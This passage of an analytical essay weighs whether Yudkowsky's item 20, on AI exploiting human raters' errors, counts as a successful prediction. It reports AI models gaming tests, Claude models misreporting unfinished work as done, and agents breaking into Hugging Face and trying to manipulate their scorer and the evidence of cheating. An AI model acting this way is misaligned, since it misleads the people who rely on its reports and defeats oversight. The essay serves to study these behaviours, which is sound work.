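The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving out the attempts with cheating doesn't solve this, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

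METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Under that definition, a person has to decide what a task allows, and METR notes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned no reward from METR, so these results are only indirect evidence about what its training rewarded. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes the name "misspecified-reward exploitation" for cases where training reinforces bad behavior because it scores well, and "task gaming" for cases where a model cheats on a task that somebody has described to it. METR observed task gaming. OpenAI may have unintentionally rewarded similar tricks in training, but a model could also have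 picked up the idea from text about people who cheat on tests.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning in item 27, that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly favors thoughts that are harder to detect. Evidence about whether models learn to avoid detection should therefore count for or against item 27, not item 20.

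### Agents that studied the scorer

During an internal safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Cotra wrote the 2021 essay about saints, sycophants and schemers.

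METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra says they kept coordinating after they had found the answers, turning to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. She compared them to students who steal an answer key, then look for the security footage that could expose them and try to swap it. Even she was surprised by how closely they had thought about the scorer.

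This incident is closer to item 18 than to item 20, because the agents were trying to interfere with the process that scored them. Students who swap the footage deceive whoever watches it, but the viewer doesn't misjudge the real footage. A strict reader could exclude the incident from item 18 too, since that item is mainly about deceiving or replacing human operators.

The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. One of these readers had taken part in the attack, which is an unusual weakness in the evidence. Axios reports that the researchers don't think this agent deceived them but can't confirm this. If it had convinced them with a false summary, it would have exploited human judgment much as item 20 describes.

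### Work that looks finished

Three months before the incident, Greenblatt had described something closer to item 20. His *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often exaggerated their achievements, played down problems and stopped before finishing. They did this most on large or difficult tasks, especially where a program couldn't easily check the result. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work.

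In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. Its summary described the leftover code as keeping the program compatible with earlier versions. When he asked directly whether it had made the change, it admitted it hadn't. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages, and reported that the job was done.

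Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. They usually gave a reasonable picture of simple work, but some write-ups convinced them that a model had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating.

He suspects that the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check work during training. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping parts of a task where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them.

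An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of completing a difficult step. If it tries and fails, the grader detects the failure 60% of the time. If it skips the step without reporting it, the grader detects the omission only 20% of the time. Trying then gets a good grade 64% of the time, and skipping gets one 80% of the time. Reporting the skipped step always gets a bad grade, so training favors skipping it without reporting it. If the grader detected 90% of both failures and omissions, trying would get a good grade 46% of the time and unreported skipping only 10%.

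Greenblatt's account comes closest to linking automated training with misled human reviewers. A model that learned to satisfy a careless grader may keep producing the same kind of work for people. He writes that the output often feels as if training had optimized it to fool "grader AIs or humans" into thinking the job was thorough. But he was observing finished models, so he couldn't tell whether AIs or humans had graded them, or how.

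Whether the behavior falls under item 20 depends on how many of the AI judge's errors are ones human raters would also make. Suppose the judge approves 30 out of 100 faulty reports. If human raters would approve 24 of the same 30, the judge has mostly learned human errors, and a model that exploits them is doing what Yudkowsky described. If human raters would approve only three of them, most of the errors are the judge's own. Greenblatt found AI reviewers surprisingly gullible, which suggests that some of their errors are not human ones. But he was misled too, since he says he often felt he was making good progress and only later realized how little the models had done.

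Greenblatt says his account relies mostly on personal observation, though he also considered other people's impressions. He gave the models very difficult tasks and often ran them unsupervised for a long time, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he isn't sure how widely that applies. He also can't always tell dishonesty from incompetence. A model that doesn't report a flaw in its work may not have noticed it, though the models often named the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any problems.

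The two models also behaved much worse for him than Anthropic's descriptions had led him to expect. He suggests that his unusual tasks explain part of the difference, and that Anthropic may have tuned the models to its own tests. Beyond his own experience, he cites a later model, Mythos Preview, which cheated about 20% of the time on impossible tasks, even when clearly told not to.

Unlike Yudkowsky in item 20, Greenblatt attached probabilities and a deadline to his expectations. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about 45% that they would almost disappear. He thought similar misbehavior was very likely to persist on work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. If he is right, the failures that remain after developers' fixes will be the ones that fool graders.

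### The broad reading

On a broad reading of item 20, all of these cases count, because people write the tests and decide what earns points, so every grader contains human mistakes. Programmers tend to test ordinary inputs and forget strange ones, which is a regular and predictable error. A model that learns to handle only ordinary inputs has exploited that error, even though no person looked at its program.

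Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is good evidence for this reading. The grader was code, but it copied the raters' habit of running only a couple of simple tests, and training against it produced faulty programs that people were more likely to approve. It would be odd to exclude this result from item 20 just because a computer ran the tests.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally that developers can't in practice translate what they want perfectly into a formal objective, however they train a model. If they're right, a human rating, an AI judge and a test suite are all imperfect attempts to express the same intention.

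They also argue that a trained model will never completely satisfy its training objective, because its data, capacity and optimization are limited. This argument fits poorly with claim 4, which concerns perfect maximization of human ratings. But it does fit Yudkowsky's doubt, in item 16, that training on an objective makes a system pursue exactly that objective.

The questioner in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* briefly considered having people score a fixed collection of described outcomes without seeing anything the AI produced, so that it could not learn to deceive them. Developers would train a reward model on those scores and use it to train the AI. He then realized that the AI would learn to game the reward model just as it would have gamed a person. Replacing raters with an automated judge therefore doesn't remove the weakness that someone who reads the claim broadly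 has in mind.

Yudkowsky makes a point of this general kind in item 19, where he says that nobody knows how to use rewards to aim a system at things in the world instead of at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". When the goal is a working program, passed tests are the sort of shallow substitute he means. If item 20, the entry about human raters, also covers every gap between a test and its purpose, it's hard to see why he listed it separately.

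### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, item 20 is about the psychology of people who give ratings. Yudkowsky expects trouble because the best theory of people's answers also predicts their mistakes. A fixed test suite has no psychology to predict. A model that stores five correct answers doesn't need to represent how the programmer thinks, or even that a programmer exists.

Those who read item 20 narrowly also object that the broad reading makes it impossible to disprove. People design every reward, and no reward is perfect, so every case of reward hacking would confirm it. That would include the boat that went in circles to collect points and the programs that gamed their scores in the 1980s, even though nobody needed a theory of human raters to expect those.

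Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how little such an expectation requires. They gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, three months after MIRI's list. A proxy reward is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. For any two ways of behaving, old and new:

if proxy(new) > proxy(old), then true(new) ≥ true(old)

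Suppose an honest sorting program passes 90% of the tests and works on 95% of real lists, while a program with stored answers passes 100% of the tests and works on 1% of real lists. Switching to the stored answers raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the tests are hackable. Skalse and colleagues find that using a narrower proxy, which leaves out some of what matters but gets the rest right, usually doesn't prevent this.

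Their definition mentions an imperfect proxy and a true reward, but not human raters. Anyone who accepts it should expect models to cheat on tests whether or not human judgment has systematic flaws.

Cheating on tests does little to show whether Yudkowsky or an optimist about human feedback was right. In 2022, an optimist who thought that raters were reliable but tests were easy to exploit, and a pessimist who thought that both were flawed, might each have given a 90% chance that coding models would cheat on tests. The Bayes factor when the models do cheat is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, which favors neither view. The optimist could even claim a small advantage, since METR's researchers recognized much of the cheating that the tests had let through.

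The narrow reading is better, but it shouldn't exclude every grader made of code. A more useful test is whether honest raters, shown the actual output, would tend to make the same mistake as the grader. They would probably reject a sorting program that contains only five stored answers, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people approved many of the faulty programs.

| Case | What the model exploited | Closest match |
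|---|---|---|
| o3 alters a timer | Program code | Item 18, loosely |
| Anthropic's model learns to cheat on programming tests | Program code | Specification gaming |
| GPT-5.6 Sol finds hidden tests and answers | Program code | Specification gaming |
| Hugging Face agents try to manipulate the scorer | The scoring system and evidence of cheating | Item 18 |
| Wen and colleagues' model passes the easiest tests | Code that copies a human habit | Item 20 |
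| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversell their work | Possibly AI judges or human raters | Item 20, if the graders made human errors |

Item 18 differs from specification gaming in that the model interferes with the grader. Altering the timer does this because it changes how the score is produced, while storing five answers passes the unaltered tests in an unintended way. METR's examples from GPT-5.6 Sol are borderline, because the model broke into material it wasn't supposed to see but then submitted an answer for scoring in the usual way.

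### Do models pursue reward itself?

Alex Turner, one of the developers of shard theory, disagrees with people who take all this cheating as evidence that models want reward. On his website, TurnTrout, he points out that in 2016 Amodei and colleagues used "reward hacking" for two different things. In one, which he calls reward optimization, an AI tries to increase its reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates it. In the other, specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to do a task. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking researchers had seen by 2025 was specification gaming.

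He explains the difference with a pizza example, in which a reward optimizer reliably prefers getting the reward without eating the pizza to eating the pizza without getting the reward. A model might write the same program, with the answers to a test stored in it, because it wants reward, because it wants to pass the test, or because training gave it a habit of taking shortcuts.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely about doing well, or repeating a phrase from text about AI. It might also want reward only as a means to something else.

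As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He argued then that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. He has withdrawn that argument because language models have read about reward before anyone starts rewarding them.

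Critics reply that his distinction isn't always clear. For example, o3's change to the timer counts as gaming the task if the timer was only an input to the score, but as reward tampering if the timer was part of the scoring system. They also point out that training that only reinforces past behavior could still produce a system that plans ahead to get reward.

Greenblatt takes a position between the two. He thinks the models seek to appear successful through a mix of habits that worked in training, rather than through a single goal. He still believes a stronger form of this tendency could be dangerous, because an AI that cared about seeming successful over longer periods would have more reason to tamper with whatever might later expose it.

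Turner says that Yudkowsky's list predicted disaster on the assumption that training produces reward optimizers. Items 18 and 20 don't forecast what models will want, though this is a fair criticism of anyone who reads them that way. Yudkowsky himself doubts that assumption in item 16, so he and Turner are closer on this point than Turner suggests.

The dispute matters for claim 4 but not for the first three claims, since a model can exploit raters' errors without wanting high ratings.

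The Hugging Face incident is the strongest recent challenge to Turner's view, because the agents kept working on the scorer after they had the answers. But they may not have valued the score for its own sake, just as a student may study the marking scheme only to pass or to avoid getting caught. To meet Turner's standard for admitting he was wrong, researchers would have to show that a system reliably chooses reward over finishing the task, in more than 70% of trials across varied tasks, and that it tries to influence the reward signal itself. Ordinary training would also have to be the cause, not instructions or examples that encouraged the behavior.

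One incident can't meet that standard, and outsiders don't know what caused it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. A finding that the agents pursued reward for its own sake would support an assumption behind claim 4, but it wouldn't show that they had learned to exploit human raters.

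## Is counting the claim as a success a retrodiction?

Whether this is a retrodiction depends on what someone counts as the success. A retrodiction explains a known result with a theory that did not clearly forecast it beforehand. In June 2022 Yudkowsky described how training on human ratings could go wrong, and some later chatbots went wrong in that way. Pointing this out is fair and isn't a retrodiction. But he didn't forecast that the chatbots of the next few years would flatter their users, so crediting him with that forecast is a retrodiction.

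### What has Yudkowsky claimed?

Yudkowsky does sometimes point out that events have supported his claims. In item 2 of MIRI's list, he imagines a superintelligence that orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build tiny machines. Critics used to ask him how he knew that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He adds that he hears this question less often since AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes.

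He makes no such remark in item 20. He doesn't mention OpenAI's robot hand or its copied summaries there, although both were public and would have helped his case.

He has also been reluctant to have his views judged by how current models behave. According to a LessWrong user who reappraised the whole list in 2026, when people say that today's models don't fit his descriptions, he usually replies that most of his claims are about "powerful" AI, that a person can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path, and that nobody should expect him to forecast near-term progress. If so, he can't claim much credit for predicting models' flattery in 2025, which was a near-term development.

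Some of Yudkowsky's defenders treat current behavior as support for the list, though not always for item 20. In the comments on the reappraisal, one took the habit Greenblatt had noticed, in which models try to look successful instead of doing the work, as evidence for item 19, where he says that nobody knows how to aim a system at things in the world. Another defended item 12, about problems that appear or return as systems become more intelligent, by mentioning o3's lying and the way Claude models had swung from flattering to cold and argumentative.

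### Could item 20 have turned out wrong?

The reviewer's main complaint about the list is that its arguments sound concrete but rely mostly on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". In item 20, the word "perfectly" makes claim 4, about perfect maximization, impossible to test on real systems.

The rest of item 20 contains no such word, but parts of it are still hard to test. Claim 2 is that a model that learns raters' judgments learns their errors. If the errors are regular and the model predicts the judgments perfectly, this is true by definition, so no chatbot could refute or confirm it. Claim 3, that optimization favors outputs that trigger the errors, could have failed in practice, but Yudkowsky leaves his readers to infer it.

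Yudkowsky had defended reasoning of this kind in late 2021, in a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had asked for advance predictions from Yudkowsky's ideas about how goal-directed systems reason. Yudkowsky objected that different kinds of ideas should be held to different standards. Astronomers found Neptune using Newton's theory of gravity, he argued, but nobody expects to find a planet using probability theory alone. He thought a mathematical idea should be judged by whether it fits the case at hand. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's ideas were precise or only suggestive, as the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity is, and that advance predictions would help him tell. He added that calculus is safe to use on planets because it is so clear how to apply it.

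Claim 2 is more like a mathematical theory, such as probability theory, while claim 3 is more like an empirical one, such as a theory of gravity. It would therefore be odd to credit Yudkowsky with a successful prediction because claim 2 came true. We need evidence on whether raters' errors are regular enough, and training strong enough, for a real chatbot to exploit them. He gave no figure for either.

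### The bets of 2021

In September 2021, nine months before the list, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with large investments and growing economic effects along the way. Yudkowsky thought AGI could arrive without much build-up. He kept saying that reality surprised people like Christiano, who thought this was nonsense and offered to bet on whatever Yudkowsky liked.

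Yudkowsky said a bet requires an actual disagreement. Both men thought their own view fitted the present world well, so both would probably forecast the next few years by extending the same graphs. Ajeya Cotra suggested picking a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would have scores above trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried that they wouldn't agree on what counted as breaking a trend.

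Christiano and Yudkowsky got further with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a computer would prove it before the world economy reached sustained growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. If Yudkowsky had said exactly 90%, the proof coming first would have favored his view by 2.7 to 1, and the growth coming first would have favored Christiano's by 6.7 to 1. But Yudkowsky was reluctant to say even 80%, partly because growth might reach 7% without much help from AI.

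Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much a single clever idea could still achieve. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had cut the computing needed for a given quality of translation by a factor of about 10 for English to French and about 100 for English to German. Yudkowsky expected more gains that large from a small amount of work, but Christiano didn't.

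These questions could have tested Yudkowsky's views against Christiano's because the two men answered them differently. A bet on item 20 probably couldn't have, since Christiano also expected AI to learn raters' errors eventually. Yudkowsky would have struggled to get him to take the other side, so the lack of a bet on raters doesn't show that Yudkowsky was avoiding a risk. Christiano's agreement also means that Yudkowsky can't count the outcome as a win over him.

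Yudkowsky made one remark in 2021 that comes close to item 20. He expected scores on standard tests to keep improving while becoming a worse measure of real ability, which is the general idea behind overoptimization. But he thought people's own sense of an AI's intelligence would be harder to game than the tests, even though developers were already optimizing for it to some extent. This was about intelligence, not truth or flattery, so it doesn't contradict item 20. Still, someone who expected chatbots to start fooling their raters within a couple of years would be unlikely to say it.

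Yudkowsky also suggested a standard easier to meet than a formal bet. He asked what events would make Christiano start to worry that Yudkowsky was right, even if Christiano's own view allowed them. Yudkowsky had already said he would concede that the world looked more like Christiano's than his if someone spent $10 trillion on training a model, or if ordinary good programmers earned $20 million a year.

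Item 20 doesn't meet this standard, because Yudkowsky names no result that would make him begin to doubt it. He could have said, for instance, that he would do so if chatbots became steadily more honest the harder developers trained them on ratings.

He was willing to do this for another item. In September 2022 he posted a question on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. He asked whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a commenter on the reappraisal, he bet the probability down to 25%. The question sets a deadline for something close to item 25, where he says that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems. The commenter pointed out that a "no" bet is ambiguous, since somebody who thinks the patterns are all simple could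 also bet "no".

### Christiano's complaint

Christiano made the charge of vagueness in 2022, before either side could cite later chatbots as evidence. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that Yudkowsky tends to identify something that matters in the long run and then assert, without argument, that it matters soon. Current evidence never seems to conflict with these predictions because they apply only from some later point. Christiano thinks that this makes Yudkowsky's record "impossible to assess" and that Yudkowsky greatly overrates it in hindsight.

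Christiano argued that if the past 20 years had really supported Yudkowsky's way of thinking, it should help Yudkowsky forecast at least some things better than people who don't share it. He offered to forecast any questions Yudkowsky thought would show this. He also offered to choose a set of questions himself, and expected to do slightly better than Yudkowsky on those.

Christiano allowed that a person could have good intuitions without a record of forecasts. Two mathematicians may disagree about whether a theorem is true because each has proved many similar theorems. They settle it by looking for a proof rather than comparing their past guesses. Yudkowsky could likewise have set out his arguments for others to examine.

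Item 20 is better as an argument than as a forecast or, in Christiano's terms, more like a sketch of a proof than a successful guess. It is short, but readers can follow each step and see where it might fail.

### A known destination and an unknown path

Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is a good answer to people who say that a theory is worthless unless it forecasts the next few years. Someone can be sure that the sea will flatten a sandcastle below the high-tide line by evening without knowing which tower will fall first.

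Smooth progress doesn't refute him either. One commenter on the reappraisal suggested that danger might depend on capability in this way:

danger = the larger of 0 and capability

Capability here is measured from the point at which a system becomes dangerous, so lower levels are negative. If capability starts at −50 and rises steadily by one unit a month, danger stays at zero for 50 months and then begins to climb, so people who watched only the danger would see no sign of the earlier growth while it was happening.

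This defense has a price. If the theory doesn't forecast which tower falls first, it gets no credit when the north tower does. Suppose a reader gives the pessimistic theory a 50% chance and thinks it 80% likely that chatbots will flatter people. She plans to raise the theory to 53% if they do. She must then be ready to lower it to 38% if they don't, because her average confidence afterwards has to equal her confidence now:

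0.8 × 53% + 0.2 × 38% = 50%

A supporter who would have cited items 13 and 14 to dismiss honest chatbots as too weak to matter should therefore not become more confident in the claim because chatbots flatter users. Anyone who does count flattery as evidence for the claim has to accept that honesty would have been stronger evidence against it.

The 2026 reviewer goes further and argues that Yudkowsky says little about the near future because his framework is too weak to predict much about the distant future. That doesn't follow, as the sandcastle example shows. However, people are confident about the sandcastle because they have watched many tides. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's confidence about the distant future has to rest on his arguments.

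### Did supporters choose the evidence afterwards?

One way to check for retrodiction is to write a rule using only the 2022 text and then apply it to every result. Under the rule for item 20, a result would count as a success if a model learned from people's ratings, the raters had made a systematic error, and training made the model exploit that error more often.

Under this rule, a supporter has to leave out o3's altered timer and most other cheating on tests, since no rater made a mistake in those cases. They also have to include results that went the other way, such as Sharma and colleagues' finding that optimization sometimes reduced sycophancy, because citing only the GPT-4o update would be selecting only favorable evidence.

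The length of the list makes selection easier, because the same behavior can count as evidence for several entries. A model that makes unfinished work look finished could support item 18 if it is deceiving its operators, item 19 if it has learned to care about appearances, or item 20 if its raters were too easily impressed. If it does none of these things, supporters can cite item 13 and say the problem hasn't appeared yet.

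Opponents can cite the same behavior as evidence. One commenter noted that current models delete all of a program's tests to get a passing result less often than earlier models did. The commenter concluded that developers can make models care more about the real goal, which counts against item 19.

Some of the evidence does not depend on a choice made afterwards. A researcher who had read item 20 in 2022 and wanted to test it would have checked whether raters prefer agreeable mistakes, whether reward models learn that preference, and whether optimization then produces more of those mistakes. Sharma and colleagues did almost exactly this in 2023, with mixed results.

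### How did the rest of the list do?

Supporters who praise item 20 should also look at the other 42 entries. The 2026 reviewer did this with the help of the first responses to the list, later research, and advice from people who knew the field better. The reviewer, who was not an alignment researcher, expected to disagree with Yudkowsky's critics as much as with Yudkowsky, but ended up more impressed by Christiano.

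The reviewer still agreed with most of the list and ticked many entries with little or no comment, including item 20, as well as items 17 and 18. The reviewer judged several others less favorably, although commenters defended them.

| Item | Yudkowsky's claim | The reviewer's objection | A commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | People can't just decide not to build AGI | Governments could prevent it for more than two years if they were serious | Yudkowsky meant that holding back delays the problem without removing it |
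| 8 | Skill at tasks we want readily carries over to tasks we don't want | Models improve much faster at the tasks companies train them on | Each new generation still improves at most things |
| 15 | Fast gains in capability seem likely and may break many safeguards at once | No such jump has happened | Danger can rise suddenly without one |
| 30 | People can't check a plan powerful enough to save the world | Models do security research better than the reviewer, who can still understand all of it | A plan on that scale could take people months or years to understand |

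The argument about item 8 shows how hard it is to score the list. The reviewer asked why companies would spend billions of dollars on training tasks in particular fields if training on mathematics alone also made models good at law and programming. One commenter answered that narrow training soon stops working, so companies need a wide variety of tasks to make progress on any of them. Another had become slightly less worried that AGI would arrive soon after seeing how little the training behind OpenAI's o1 and o3 carried over to other skills. They agreed that nobody could settle the matter without figures from the companies.

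After one commenter objected, the reviewer also withdrew a passage about item 19, admitting that it attacked a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim. The reviewer still thought the claim was a weak argument for danger.

A tick from this reviewer means that an entry seems true, not that it was a successful forecast. The reviewer concludes that the parts of Yudkowsky's view that have held up are too vague to distinguish him from less pessimistic people. Item 20 fits that description fairly well. Claims 1 to 3 aren't especially vague, but Christiano accepted nearly the same thing while expecting a much better outcome.

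So item 20 does little to show that Yudkowsky predicts better than his colleagues. Items 8, 15 and 30 would be better tests, because other researchers disputed them. The reviewer judges that all three have done badly so far, although item 15 could still come true.

### What did the older arguments mean?

Supporters can also give Yudkowsky too much credit by calling a claim a forecast if it looks right and a possibility he was only warning about if it looks wrong.

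For example, one commenter on the reappraisal had read a lot of MIRI's work and understood MIRI to expect an AI that would improve itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed. That now looks unlikely, and people say that MIRI had merely not ruled it out. The commenter wasn't sure whether to believe them, but knew that relying on MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions.

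Another commenter pointed to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, which contains the warning about smiling faces. In it he doesn't commit to a view of how fast AI will improve, and argues that people should be ready for the fastest plausible case. This supports his defenders, at least for that text. But a reader who accepts that he raised an AI improving itself in days only as a possibility should read item 20 just as strictly. On that reading, item 20 at most implies that a chatbot will flatter its raters.

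The original wording sometimes settles such arguments. In item 4 of MIRI's list, Yudkowsky writes that restraint by powerful groups can't remove the time limit unless progress in computer hardware and software stops completely worldwide. The reviewer cited a newer book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI as evidence that Yudkowsky no longer believes item 4. But in 2022 he had already allowed for a worldwide halt, so supporting one later is not a clear reversal. Item 20 is worded too generally to help in the same way.

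### Do the critics pass the same test?

People who now say that everyone could have predicted flattery may have hindsight bias themselves, so their opinion is better evidence if they already held it in 2022.

Christiano expected AI to learn raters' errors and regarded most of the list's points as old. The two DeepMind researchers who commented on item 20 accepted that raters err systematically. All three gave these views in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's flattery could have influenced them.

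The 2026 reviewer's judgment that the claim succeeded is weaker evidence because the reviewer had already seen several years of sycophantic chatbots. A critic who wrote nothing about human raters until 2023 and then called the problem obvious has given no evidence of expecting it beforehand.

Christiano's version is also no more precise than Yudkowsky's, since it has no date, probability or measurable result. If item 20 is too vague to count as a successful forecast, so is Christiano's statement, though it counts in his favor that he never claimed it was one.

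The reviewer's praise for Christiano has the same selection problem. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expected developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. The reviewer thinks this describes AI in 2026 very well. But this expectation is one of 27 disagreements in the reply, and the reviewer picked it after seeing what happened.

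One commenter thought Christiano was ahead of Yudkowsky, but not by a lot. Christiano had apparently lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano had also recently told the commenter that he gave only a 40% chance to advanced AI arriving slowly, by which he means the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

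Christiano chose his examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes in much the same way. He mentions that Yudkowsky wrongly bet against physicists finding the Higgs boson and expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry. Christiano says these are the relevant predictions he knows best, so, like item 20, they are not a fair sample of Yudkowsky's record.

Finally, critics and supporters should follow the same rule about who shares credit for a successful prediction. The first version of the reappraisal described Yudkowsky as surrounded by people who had predicted AI's path well. One commenter objected that only Christiano had. Another replied that several people, themselves included, had read Christiano's arguments at the time and agreed with them, and so had made the same predictions. If agreeing in advance counts for Christiano's allies, it also counts for researchers who accepted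 the argument of item 20 in the summer of 2022, including those who rejected Yudkowsky's conclusions.
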